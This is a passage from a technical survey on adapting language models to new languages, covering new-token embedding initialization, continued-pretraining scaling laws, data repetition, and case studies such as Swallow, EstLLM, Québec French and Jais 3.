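In Joshi and colleagues' results, the starting loss separates very bad starts from decent ones but doesn't distinguish between good methods, which is when a developer would most want to use it. Across the 22 configurations with both measurements, the rank correlation between starting loss and later loss works out at about 0.7, but among the 12 that started below 7.5 it is about −0.1. Joshi and colleagues draw the slightly broader conclusion that the starting loss is an unreliable guide.

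A method's starting loss can be a poor guide to its loss after training. Stretching the output vectors inflated the new tokens' scores and produced the worst starting loss, but 50 training steps brought the model's loss below that of FOCUS. Training can evidently correct oversized scores faster than it can supply missing information about a token. Using the longest subword as the embedding gave the second-lowest starting loss but finished 15th of 22.

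The subword mean beat every method that relied on outside vectors. The FOCUS test used public Hindi word vectors instead of training new ones on text split with the new tokenizer, so it may understate how well the original method works. Using different rules for embeddings and output vectors helped little, with the best combination lowering the loss from 2.75 to 2.72. Joshi and colleagues caution that differences among the leading methods shrink with further training. They recommend running each candidate for 50 steps, less than 1% of their longest run, before choosing one.

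### Training the new vectors before the rest of the model

Many developers first train only the vocabulary vectors, with the other layers frozen. Gosal and colleagues did this on 15 billion tokens, nine parts Arabic to one part English, before training the full model. They report that it improved the Arabic loss by up to 2%.

Training the old vectors along with the new ones can damage the model. Smith and colleagues trained only the new vectors in the first stage of the Liquid AI expansion. When they tried training the old ones too, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed at 61.3%, but the score on a programming test fell from 43.9% to 1.8% and the model began to repeat itself. They suggest that the old vectors probably drifted away from the values the frozen layers were trained to work with. The model used one matrix for both embeddings and output vectors, which may have made the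 problem worse. Gosal and colleagues trained all the vectors without reporting such damage, but they mostly tested the finished models on tasks with fixed answers, which would not reveal it.

Training the new vectors while the old ones stay frozen doesn't complete the adaptation. In Smith and colleagues' model, changing the vocabulary lowered Vietnamese accuracy on a translated MMLU from 35.8% to 25.6%, about chance. Training the new vectors raised it to 38.8%, and then training the whole model raised it to 47.4%.

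### Learning from the old tokenization

Next-token prediction is a slow way to teach a model what a new token means when the model already understands the word in pieces. The subword mean transfers little of that understanding. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) added biomedical terms as single tokens to eight models and asked each model to define them. A larger language model judged 95.8% of the definitions correct when the terms were split into their original pieces, but only 18.6% when the new tokens started from the subword mean. The model's layers assemble the meaning of a word like "palatable", which isn't stored in the vectors for "pal", "at" and "able".

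Their method, self-distillation, makes the original model the teacher. It collects short passages that contain the new token and runs each passage through the model twice, once with the old pieces and once with the new token in their place. It then adjusts the new embedding e to minimize

the average over pairs (i, j) of ‖Hₑ(new split)ᵢ − H(old split)ⱼ‖²,

where H is the final layer's hidden state, and i and j are the positions of the same later token in the two splits. The model's layers and old embeddings stay frozen. With at most 25 passages of 50 tokens per new token, one GPU can process 2,500 tokens in under ten minutes.

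Four models averaged 73.2% on French multiple-choice tests with their original tokenization. With new tokens for frequent French words and no further training of the models, the average was 52.7% with random starting vectors, 61.5% with the mean of the subword vectors, 70.8% with next-token training of the new embeddings, and 72.9% with self-distillation. On Mistral 7B, for which a multilingual version of the hypernetwork from *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* was available, the hypernetwork scored 66.1% and self-distillation 68.5%.

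These tests measure how well a model handles the new tokens as input. Self-distillation can't teach the model to produce them, because the teacher has no output vectors for tokens it never had. Dobler and colleagues suggest learning the output vectors by next-token prediction at the same time. In models that use one matrix for both input and output vectors, an embedding can also grow so long that its token's score far exceeds all the others. When this happened with Llama 3.2 3B, the model got none of the definitions right. Adding a scaled-down next-token loss raised its accuracy to 79.5%.

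### Tying new tokens to English words

Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment*, keep the connection to an English word throughout training. Their method, MATE, aligns words in parallel text to build a dictionary, then gives each new word t its most frequent English counterpart a, the anchor. The first k of the d numbers in its vector are the anchor's own:

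e(t) = [a₁ … a_k, p₁ … p_(d−k)].

The remaining numbers, p, start as copies of the anchor's values but train independently. The output vector follows the same rule. In OLMo 3 7B, 87.5% of each vector is shared, so a new token needs 512 numbers of its own per vector instead of 4,096. About 380,000 new words from ten languages add 0.39 billion parameters, compared with 3.12 billion without sharing.

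After continued pretraining on parallel text, MATE answered 45.0% of questions exactly right on XQuAD, a multilingual question-answering test, compared with 38.4% for an ordinary extension that started from the subword mean. But Soegeng and colleagues matched the two models by parameter count, which left the ordinary extension with only about 47,500 new tokens. A fairer comparison keeps MATE's vocabulary and changes only the vectors. With random starting vectors, the model scored 29.7% on XQuAD, and with copies of the anchor's vector and no tying, it scored 44.4%. On reading comprehension, copying beat MATE, 43.8% to 41.0%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the English starting point, and tying mainly saves parameters.

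A single anchor could be a poor fit for a word with several meanings, such as the Chinese word 加油, which can mean "refuel" or "cheer". MATE chose the right English translation for 53.7% of ambiguous Chinese words in context, compared with 45.5% for the model without new tokens. This suggests that tying does no serious harm, though the test didn't include an untied version. Bad dictionaries are probably a bigger risk. When a language model rated the word pairs from 0 to 5, the average was 4.80 overall but only 1.84 for Burmese.

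### How much of the advantage survives

In Gosal and colleagues' experiments, the differences between starting methods nearly disappeared during training. With 32,000 added Arabic tokens, the first-step loss was 7.22 for the mean of all tokens, 5.47 for the subword mean and 4.8 for the projection from Jais. After training on 39.7 billion tokens, about half of them Arabic, the Arabic losses were 0.659, 0.653 and 0.649 (rescaled to Llama 2's original tokens), so the best and worst methods were 1.6% apart. Borrowing from ten similar tokens instead of five changed the loss by 0.007, more than the gap between the subword mean and the projection, so the order of the better methods means little.

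The advantage lasted longer in Joshi and colleagues' Hindi runs. On MILU-Hindi, a knowledge test, their best method led the mean of all tokens by 25.0 points after 500 steps, 10.5 after 1,500 and 6.4 after 3,500 (about 29 billion tokens). The lead had nearly stopped shrinking by the end. The Arabic result may differ because Gosal and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times higher and trained for nearly three times as many steps, so their new vectors could move much further from a bad start. Joshi and colleagues also made this long comparison only against the weakest method, and the subword mean would presumably have trailed by much less.

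Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral 7B and compared the subword mean with self-distillation. At the start, self-distillation scored 44.2% and the subword mean 36.2%. This 8.0-point gap shrank to 2.1 points after a moderate amount of training that updated only the vocabulary vectors and the first and last layers.

The subword mean is therefore a reasonable default for a run of tens of billions of tokens at a high learning rate, where better methods lower the loss by less than 1%. Self-distillation takes only ten minutes and could still improve the finished model when the run is short or keeps the learning rate low to protect the model's English.

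## How many target-language tokens adaptation takes

Developers have used from under a billion to more than 200 billion tokens to adapt models, and each additional token helps less as the total grows. Fujii and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 70B Swallow models on their Japanese benchmarks after roughly every 20 billion training tokens. The first 20 billion brought the largest gain, but the average score was still rising for all three models when training stopped at about 100 billion.

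The curve probably makes short runs look worse than they are. All the scores for a given model size come from one run, with a learning-rate schedule planned for 100 billion tokens. After 20 billion tokens, the rate was still at about 90% of its peak, and models usually improve as the rate falls. A run planned for 20 billion tokens would have finished its decay by then and probably scored higher than Swallow did. Some of the late improvement may also come from the falling learning rate rather than the additional text.

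These token counts use Swallow's extended vocabulary. Encoding the same Japanese text with Llama 2's original vocabulary takes more than twice as many tokens.

### A scaling law for adaptation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. For models trained from scratch, the usual form is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

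L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a limited model, and the third is the penalty for limited training.

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, extended this law to continued pretraining. They trained models of 40 sizes, from about 50 million to 5.5 billion parameters, in three ways: on English from scratch, on Chinese from scratch, and on Chinese starting from the English model of the same size. Each run used 20 tokens per parameter, or 110 billion tokens for the largest model. For the models that started from English, the loss on unseen Chinese text followed

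L = E + A/N^α + B′/(D^β′ N^γ).

Zheng and colleagues kept the values of E, A and α from the models trained from scratch, reasoning that neither the predictability of Chinese nor the capacity of a network depends on the starting weights. Only the third term differs, in two ways. The new factor N^γ, with γ = 0.08, makes the penalty for limited training smaller in larger models, perhaps because a larger model learns more from English that also applies to Chinese. The exponent on D is 0.20, compared with 0.30 from scratch, so additional tokens reduce the penalty more slowly and an adapted model gradually loses part of its large initial advantage.

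The dependence on size seems specific to adaptation. When Zheng and colleagues fitted the extended formula to the models trained from scratch, γ was −0.005, practically zero. But their larger base models had also trained on more English, so the γ for adapted models may partly reflect the amount of English training.

A model pretrained on English reached a given Chinese loss with 25% to 50% fewer tokens than a model trained from scratch. At 5.5B parameters, the pretrained model needed 70 billion tokens to reach the loss that the other reached with 110 billion, a saving of 40 billion tokens, or 36%. As training continued, the percentage saved fell but the number of tokens saved kept growing. These figures don't count the tokens used for English pretraining, which is reasonable for a developer who downloads an existing base model.

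The printed constants can't reproduce these savings. Zheng and colleagues give the exponents to only two decimal places, and at 100 billion tokens a change of 0.005 in β′ changes the third term by about 13%. With these constants, the adapted 5.5B model would fall behind the one trained from scratch after about 10 billion tokens, but in the experiment it was still well ahead at 70 billion. The law gives the general shape of the curve but isn't precise enough for calculating a budget.

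### Whether adaptation favors larger models

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model leaves less compute for text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptation shifts the best balance toward larger models. For a budget of C arithmetic operations, their estimates of the best size are

N = 4.79 C^0.385 for adaptation, and N = 0.324 C^0.429 for training from scratch.

At realistic compute budgets, the best model size is larger for adaptation than for training from scratch, but this isn't a general property of adaptation. The difference comes entirely from the coefficient in the formula for model size, which is 4.79 for adaptation and 0.324 for training from scratch. The exponents have the opposite effect. As the budget grows, the best model size grows more slowly in adaptation (an exponent of 0.385 against 0.429), and the best amount of text grows faster (0.615 against 0.571). At 10²¹ operations,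 the formulas give 0.58 billion parameters for adaptation and 0.33 billion for training from scratch. The relative gap narrows with more compute and closes at around 4 × 10²⁶ operations, far beyond the budget of any adaptation described here.

It may also hold only for well-trained base models. Zheng and colleagues point out that their larger models benefited from more English training, and that a large but undertrained base might not be the better choice.

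### When training from scratch catches up

If each additional token helps an adapted model less, a model trained from scratch should eventually overtake it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) observed this in *ATLAS*. They trained multilingual base models on 420 languages, continued training them on one language at a time, and compared them with models of the same size trained from scratch on that language. The models ranged from 9 million to 8.5 billion parameters.

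For 2B models in eight languages, the adapted model had the lower loss at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Training from scratch converged fastest in English, even though English made up 5% of the base model's training and each of the other seven languages only 1.4%.

Larger models reach the crossover later. Longpre and colleagues estimate the compute at which it happens as

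C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65,

and dividing by 6N, the approximate number of operations per token, gives the number of tokens. The result is about 206 billion tokens for a 2B model, in the middle of the measured range, and about 465 billion for a 7B model. (A second version of the formula in *ATLAS* has a constant nine times larger. It would put the crossover for a 2B model at 1.9 trillion tokens, which contradicts the measurements.)

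The estimate assumes that every token is new text, although few languages have 200 billion tokens of text to train on. It also comes from a single multilingual mix, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a different mix or a shorter pretraining run would move the crossover. The length of pretraining is itself unclear, since it is 1 billion tokens in the main text and 1 trillion in the appendix. The larger figure is more plausible because, according to the appendix, the length was meant to reflect real practice.

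Zheng and colleagues saw no crossover, most likely because their runs were too short. Their 2B models stopped at about 40 billion tokens, less than a third of the earliest crossover in *ATLAS*. Their 5.5B model stopped at 110 billion, while the *ATLAS* formula puts the crossover for that size at around 400 billion. Both studies indicate that training from scratch eventually wins, as an exponent of 0.20 against 0.30 implies, but they differ on how soon. Zheng and colleagues thought closing the gap might take several orders of magnitude more training, while the *ATLAS* results for 2B models put the crossover at four to seven times the length of Zheng's runs.

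The crossover matters little in practice for most languages. A developer with 30 billion tokens of text is far below it, and a model trained from scratch on one language would also lack the base model's ability in English.

### How long the base model trained

Longpre and colleagues leave the cause of the crossover open. One plausible cause is the length of the base model's own training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), by Liew and Kato, reports that further training helps less when the base is overtrained, meaning that it has trained on much more text than is efficient for its size. Their formula, as it appears in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), is

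L = E + A D′^(−α₁) D^(−α₂ + α₃ log D′) + B N^(−β),

where D is the number of pretraining tokens and D′ the number of tokens in the further training. Collecting the powers of D′ gives it an exponent of −(α₁ − α₃ log D). With a positive α₃, a longer pretraining run brings this exponent closer to zero, so the loss falls more slowly with each further token. A heavily trained base starts from a lower loss but has a flatter curve ahead of it.

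This would fit both sets of experiments. If the appendix of *ATLAS* is right, its 2B base model had trained on 500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Zheng's base models. The support is indirect, though, because Liew and Kato studied specialist subjects, not new languages. *Optimal Splitting* also fitted their formula to its own data, and a different law predicted the loss better.

Another possible explanation for the crossover is loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning new material. *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested this by training small models on one language after another and checking how well they could then learn a further language. Learning began to worsen after the first cycle in models of 5 and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh in a model of 83 million. Since the loss comes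 later in larger models, it probably doesn't explain the crossover in a 2B model that has been pretrained only once.

Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, built the length of pretraining into a law for language adaptation. They adapted English-Arabic models of 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters to French, using bases that had trained on P = 15, 31 or 279 tokens per parameter. Their most accurate formula was

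L = E + A/N^α + B q^ν/D^β(P) + C/(q + ε)^γ + F/P^η.

Here D is the number of adaptation tokens, q is the share of replayed English and Arabic, and ε is a tiny constant. The third term penalizes limited adaptation, and the penalty grows with the share of replay. The fourth term, called a barrier in the paper, rises steeply as replay approaches zero. Pretraining affects the loss in two ways. The last term lowers the achievable loss as P grows, and the exponent β(P) makes the speed of learning French depend on P.

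Goffinet and colleagues fitted the formula to the base models with 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, then predicted the French loss for those with 279. The predictions were off by 0.7% on average, compared with 3.4% for an earlier law that ignores pretraining. They also used the fitted curves to calculate the shortest run that would bring the 8.1B model's French loss to 1.8 or below while raising its English and Arabic loss by no more than 2%. The result was 8.9 tokens per parameter with 34% replay, or about 72 billion tokens, of which some 48 billion are French. A different loss target would change this estimate.

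### When the text runs out

Many languages don't have 48 billion tokens of usable text, so developers train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that when a model trains on a single corpus, repeating the text for up to about four passes works nearly as well as training on new text. Further passes give useful gains until roughly 16, and the model stops improving at about 40.

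A corpus mixed with plenty of English can take more repetition. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion distinct tokens, mixed it with English that never repeated, and trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters from scratch. The number of passes is

k = h × (total training tokens) / (distinct target-language tokens),

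where h is the target language's share of the mix. With 100 million tokens of German at 10% of a 20-billion-token run, k is 20. The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Beyond a certain point, the German loss began to rise because the model was memorizing the text. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance to the constant supply of new English text, and they found similar results for French and Swahili.

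In their law, k passes over U distinct tokens are worth as much as

U × [1 + ρ(1 − e^(−(k−1)/ρ))]

tokens of new text, where ρ is a fitted constant. The second pass counts almost fully, later passes count for less and less, and the total never exceeds (1 + ρ)U.

Larger models reached a lower loss from the same text but memorized it sooner. With 50 million German tokens, the best German share of the mix was 9.5% for the 101M model and 1.9% for the 539M model. Developers usually adapt base models at least ten times larger than these, so 15 to 20 passes may be too many. The experiments also trained all their models from scratch instead of adapting pretrained ones.

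Developers can sometimes avoid repeating text by filtering it less strictly. Sedova and colleagues tested this on English web pages ranked by quality. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 when the scarce text came only from the top 1% of pages and 2.33 when it came from the rest of the top 10%. The wider selection was slightly lower in quality but needed less repetition.

Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2024), in *M³ Scaling Law*, compared repetition with other ways to stretch a small corpus. In the 2026 version of the paper, they trained small models on English and either Japanese, Indonesian or Swahili. Some runs used only the target language, some used a constant mix, and some had two stages, with more of the target language in the second. Their law predicts the loss on the target language as

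L = (A/M′^α + B/D′^β + E) × R.

M′ and D′ are the size of the model and the amount of text, both discounted for repetition, and D′ includes English text at a reduced weight. R is the penalty for diluting the target language. If s is its share of the whole run and s_f its share of the final stage, then

R = s^(−γ) for a constant mix, and R = s_f^(−γ) × (s/s_f)^(−γ₂) for several stages.

For Japanese, γ was 0.1021 and γ₂ was 0.0434. If Japanese makes up 10% of all training tokens, a constant mix multiplies the loss by 0.1^(−0.1021) ≈ 1.27. Saving all the Japanese for a final Japanese-only stage multiplies it by 0.1^(−0.0434) ≈ 1.11.

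Akimoto and colleagues found that training on the target language alone worked best when text in that language was plentiful. When it was scarcer, training in two stages worked best, and a constant mix was never best in any setting they tried. Continued pretraining also has two stages, so this result is a good argument for it when text is scarce. The argument is probably stronger for a developer who downloads a base model, because they counted the first stage against the budget and the developer doesn't have to run it.

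Under one derived rule, the best number of passes over the target-language text is roughly D*/D_T, where D_T is the amount of text available and D* is the amount that would be ideal for the compute budget when training on the target language alone. If 40 billion tokens would be ideal and 10 billion exist, the model should make about four passes. D* grows with the compute budget, so the best number of passes does too. The rule is accurate only for small numbers of passes.

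On held-out runs, the M³ law reached an average R² of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The law of Sedova and colleagues reached 0.62 and the *ATLAS* law 0.35. In a test of Goffinet and colleagues' formulas on two-stage runs, the simplest version, in which pretraining only lowers the achievable loss, scored 0.70 and the full formula scored 0.55, reversing their earlier ranking. Researchers evidently haven't settled on the right formula. All of these laws predict loss rather than task scores, and Akimoto and colleagues' models were too small to score above zero on many tasks.

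*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends including scarce text in pretraining as early as possible, based on experiments with specialist subjects. For languages, however, Akimoto and colleagues found that the target-language share of the first training stage had only a weak effect when the overall share and the final stage's share were held fixed. Developers whose base model is already finished also cannot follow the advice to include the text early.

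### What different budgets bought

Below 1 billion tokens, loss can fall with little change in what the model can do. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) continued pretraining 1B and 3B models on up to 400 million tokens of company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The loss fell most between 50 and 200 million tokens and began to flatten at about 250 million. But the filings are in English, which the models had already been trained on, and loss on a new language presumably takes far more text to flatten. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA on half a billion tokens of Chinese and its response quality barely changed, while Chaudhary's small Nepali models stayed near chance on reading comprehension.

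Training on tens of billions of tokens clearly improves performance on tasks, and most of what is known about training at this scale comes from Swallow. The table shows the scores Fujii and colleagues reported on some of the Japanese tests before and after training on all 100 billion tokens.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia questions (NIILC) | 34.1 → 59.7 | 41.7 → 64.0 | 52.6 → 69.6 |
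| Commonsense questions | 38.5 → 48.1 | 70.0 → 78.4 | 86.9 → 93.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 79.2 → 85.7 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 90.8 → 91.8 |
| Arithmetic (MGSM) | 7.6 → 12.4 | 13.2 → 20.4 | 35.6 → 48.4 |
| English-to-Japanese translation | 17.8 → 25.1 | 21.5 → 27.2 | 26.4 → 30.4 |
| Japanese-to-English translation | 17.4 → 15.1 | 19.8 → 17.7 | 24.0 → 23.0 |

The effect of the same number of training tokens varied widely by task. The adapted 7B model beat the unadapted 70B model on encyclopedia questions (59.7 to 52.6) but remained far behind it on arithmetic (12.4 to 35.6). Knowledge of facts that Japanese sources cover well seems to depend mainly on how much Japanese the model has trained on, while arithmetic depends much more on the size and quality of the base model. Translation into English got slightly worse at every model size.

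A loss curve can't show such differences because it averages over every token of ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues did check that task performance improved along with loss. They adapted one 1.4B English model separately to French, Russian and Chinese, and each version improved on benchmarks in its new language, with the largest gain in French. But the savings of 25% to 50% and the crossover in *ATLAS* are both based on loss, and neither study shows how many tokens a model needs to reach a given accuracy.

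Above 100 billion tokens, the choice of base model matters more. Swallow's scores were still rising at that point, but its base model, Llama 2, had trained on almost no Japanese. A base model that already handles the language well has less to gain from the same text and can even get worse, as the 2026 re-tests of Japanese models found for two adaptations of Qwen.

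## When the base model already knows the language

In *Language Adaptation on a Tight Academic Compute Budget*, Dobler and de Melo (2024) adapted Mistral 7B to German and Arabic with the computing resources of a typical university group, which they describe as perhaps two or four GPUs, with long runs only on weekends and holidays. The Arabic models beat several baselines. One of them, *mistral7b ar tokenizer swap pure bf16*, was trained on 8 billion tokens of Arabic web text, according to its model card. The German models scored below Mistral 7B itself. A specialized German tokenizer encoded text more efficiently but did not significantly improve scores. Dobler and de Melo conclude that continued pretraining doesn't always help with languages the base model already covers well.

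Good coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model with nothing left to learn should stay at the same level, and the German models got worse. Either the new text was worse than the German that Mistral 7B had learned from, or the training damaged abilities the model already had. Replacing the tokenizer probably didn't cause the decline, because the models that kept the original tokenizer did about as well.

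A small gain can therefore occur because the model had little left to learn, the text was poor, or training damaged the model. The right fix depends on the cause, since better text won't help a model that has little left to learn and a lower learning rate won't fix a bad corpus.

### The same Estonian text for two base models

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) gave nearly identical training to two models with different prior knowledge of Estonian, the more English-centric Llama 3.1 8B and the massively multilingual Apertus 8B.

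The main training mix had 35.7 billion tokens. Of these, 8.6 billion were Estonian, from a national corpus of web pages, literature and academic writing. The rest was mathematics (9.5 billion), text with added instruction exercises (7.4 billion), general English (6.9 billion) and program code (3.3 billion). A warm-up stage on a smaller, more carefully selected mix brought the total to about 48 billion tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this training, except in the last two rows, which show BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

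| Estonian test | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 67.0 → 77.2 | 76.8 → 78.8 |
| National exams | 44.7 → 57.0 | 60.7 → 63.6 |
| Grammar | 65.8 → 87.5 | 78.9 → 83.4 |
| Declension | 58.7 → 61.9 | 47.8 → 52.3 |
| Trivia | 30.0 → 44.9 | 32.9 → 38.9 |
| Pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) | 59.6 → 74.0 | 71.1 → 75.2 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 53.2 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 73.0 |
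| Everyday physical reasoning (GlobalPIQA) | 53.0 → 78.0 | 73.0 → 79.0 |
| Average of the eight | 54.0 → 69.5 | 63.6 → 68.0 |
| English-to-Estonian translation | 13.5 → 28.1 | 25.0 → 27.4 |
| Estonian-to-English translation | 33.7 → 36.8 | 38.5 → 37.4 |

Llama was initially weaker in Estonian and gained more, 15.5 points on average compared with 4.4 for the other model. Its largest gains were on XCOPA and GlobalPIQA, where each question has two options and it had started barely above chance.

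But the training text evidently contained facts that Apertus failed to pick up, since it started 2.9 points ahead of Llama on trivia and finished 6.0 points behind. One possible reason is the learning rate, which Dorkin and colleagues chose by testing three values on Llama and then reused for Apertus. The 74 Estonian-speaking students who compared answers from the finished chat models also preferred the version built on Llama. Dorkin and colleagues conclude that a base model's initial ability in a language doesn't reliably predict its ability after adaptation. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that the base model that is better at a language doesn't always produce the better adapted model.

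In preliminary runs, they trained Llama on Estonian text alone, which shows the effect of the text more directly. The 8.6 billion tokens of the national corpus raised the average on seven of the tests from 54.1% to 62.2%. FineWeb-2, a web corpus with 15.9 billion Estonian tokens, raised it to 61.3%, and a mix of 19.1 billion tokens, mostly from the web, raised it to 59.6%. The smallest corpus did best, though the differences are modest. The researchers read samples of FineWeb-2 and found many low-quality, machine-translated websites.

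The same runs show apparent damage from training. Accuracy on declension fell from 58.7% to between 42.7% and 48.2%, depending on the corpus, although ordinary Estonian text is full of correctly declined nouns. The full mix, which includes the same national corpus, raised accuracy to 61.9%. On trivia and XCOPA, Estonian text alone did about as well as the full mix. The model had probably become worse at handling the test, which presents solved examples followed by a multiple-choice question, rather than forgotten how Estonian declension works. The full run was more than five times as long, so Dorkin and colleagues can't tell whether the other kinds of text or the additional training made the difference.

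Repeating the Estonian text improved the scores only slightly. The average across the eight tests was 69.5% after one pass, 70.2% after two and 70.5% after three. This suggests that the model had learned most of what it could from this corpus, though it might still learn more Estonian from other text.

### Québec French

Dialects are a hard case because the base model usually knows the standard language well and the available text is scarce. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) adapted nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to Québec French. They varied the base model, the kind of text and the share of standard French in the mix. Each run used 30 million tokens and trained only small added matrices (LoRA).

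In their main test, the model picks the meaning of a Québec expression from ten options. A matching test uses standard French expressions. Scores are macro-F1, which resembles accuracy but gives each possible answer equal weight.

Training on formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) raised the score of CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.35 billion parameters, from 27.5 to 35.7. Six other models gained between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The two models that started with the highest scores, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, lost 1.4 and 2.2 points.

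Khan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends strongly on what the base model already knows, and that stronger models reach a ceiling. It is plausible that stronger models gain less, but not that they reach a ceiling, since even the best initial score, from Qwen2.5 14B, was only 39.1, which left most of the expressions to learn. The pattern also depends on three of the nine models, because the starting scores of the other six don't predict their gains. CroissantLLM gained the most even though it was built specifically for French and English, so general exposure to French doesn't rule out a large gain on a dialect.

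More likely, the training was too light to teach the larger models much. Every model used the same LoRA settings and low learning rate, and Khan and colleagues caution that this setup may underestimate what larger models could gain.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Training only on informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered the Québec score in eight of the nine models, by 3.3 to 7.8 points, and raised the standard French score in all nine. For CroissantLLM, removing Québec literature from the full mix lowered the Québec score from 33.7 to 28.3, while removing Wikipedia, a source twice as large, left it unchanged. Doubling a mix of formal and informal text to 60 million tokens added 0.1 points. The literature is older, public-domain work that probably contains more of the traditional expressions in the test than forum posts do, so forum text might do better on a test of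 current slang.

Choosing a training mix by perplexity would have led to the wrong choice. Without the literature, CroissantLLM's perplexity on held-out Québec text improved from 15.91 to 10.46, but its knowledge of Québec expressions declined. Khan and colleagues explain that removing the literature made the held-out text easier to predict. Developers comparing training mixes need to measure perplexity on the same text each time.

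CroissantLLM also got worse at standard French. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, its score fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text. A model that always gives the same answer scores between 33 and 40 on this measure if that answer is correct half to two-thirds of the time, so the adapted model may have mostly stopped distinguishing between yes and no. In a run on mixed text, replacing half the training tokens with standard French raised the score from 40.8 to 50.1 and left the Québec score about the same. This suggests that much of the loss was damage from training, though the test has only 178 questions. The average over four standard French tasks hardly changed with replay, because the model got worse at judging the sentiment of film reviews, which offset the improvement.

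### Arabic in Jais 3

Jais 3 tests adaptation on a much larger scale, with six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Each started from a finished K2 Horizon chat model that could already handle Arabic. The larger K2 Horizon models had been trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens, about 7% of them multilingual. Jais 3 kept their tokenizer, which had been built from a sample that was roughly a quarter Arabic. After the main run of 201.5 billion tokens, the developers trained each model on another 3.5 billion tokens of selected text while lowering the learning rate.

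The developers ran out of natural Arabic text long before reaching this budget. Arabic web pages and literature supplied only 19% of the main run, or about 38 billion tokens. Translated and synthetic text supplied 44%, including 25 billion tokens of English rewritten as Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. They chose and weighted the Arabic sources to cover what K2 Horizon lacked, such as dialects, so the run was partly an attempt to teach the model varieties of Arabic it had rarely seen.

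*Jais 3* reports that the finished models average 9 to 35 points more on Arabic tests than the K2 Horizon models they started from. Adapting a model that already knows the language can therefore still help, but continued pretraining doesn't explain the whole gain. The developers followed it with fine-tuning on about 41 billion tokens and with reinforcement learning that rewarded skills the evaluation also tests, including Arabic grammatical analysis and instruction following.

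Comparisons with other open models suggest that specializing in Arabic gives a smaller advantage at larger sizes. On ArabicMMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, Jais 3 leads the best competitor in its size group by 7.3 points at 0.9B, 8.1 at 3.7B and 1.2 at 7B. At 32B it trails Gemma 4 31B, a general model, by 1.0 point, and at 375B it is about level with the best general model. The gap may narrow partly because all of these larger models score close to 90% on the test. At 375B, Jais 3 still clearly leads in following instructions about matters such as Arabic punctuation and word forms, scoring 93.9% against 81.7% for the best open competitor.

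### How to find the cause before a long run

Room for improvement is the easiest of these factors to measure, because a developer can give the base model the same questions in English and in the target language without any training. On Belebele, a reading test translated into many languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3% in English and 67.0% in Estonian, a gap of 20.3 points, and its Estonian score rose by 10.2 points after continued pretraining. Apertus 8B scored 82.7% and 76.8%, a gap of 5.9 points, and its Estonian score rose by 2.0. But both models answered only about 30% of Estonian trivia questions correctly at first, and both improved on them. A small gap on translated tests is therefore much better evidence that little is left to learn if the model also scores high on tests written in the language. Long-run gains also depend on how heavily the base model was pretrained, since scaling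 laws suggest that heavily trained models improve more slowly.

A developer can detect poor text by training copies of the same base model on equal amounts of two corpora, one corpus per copy, and measuring each copy's loss on the same well-edited text from outside both corpora. If the loss falls on new text from the training corpus but not on the outside text, the model is learning the peculiarities of the corpus, such as the style of machine translation. The developer still needs native-language tests, because the outside text may contain few of the expressions or facts that users care about.

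Damage shows up in abilities that the new text should not affect, such as arithmetic, English reading or choosing between yes and no. Repeating a short run with a lower learning rate, or with some text like the base model's original data added, can confirm the cause. If the lost scores return with the same new corpus, the way the model was trained caused the damage. Individual test scores matter because an average can hide a large loss.

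These comparisons take much less compute than a full adaptation. At the speed of the 7B Swallow run, four pilot runs of 2 billion tokens each would take about 800 hours in total on one A100, compared with 10,000 for Swallow. The learning rate should decay fully by the end of each pilot.

Early training loss is a poor basis for the decision. In the 0.9B Jais 3 model, the loss fell from 2.81 to 1.74 in the first 500 of 11,141 updates and then only to 1.54 by the end of the main run. *Jais 3* attributes the early drop to the model adjusting to the new mix of text. Pilot runs can reveal damage and rank corpora, but they probably underestimate slow gains in factual knowledge. A flat result after 2 billion tokens is therefore a weaker reason to give up than a clear drop in native-language test scores that persists with better text and a lower learning rate.

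## Loss of English ability and the role of English data

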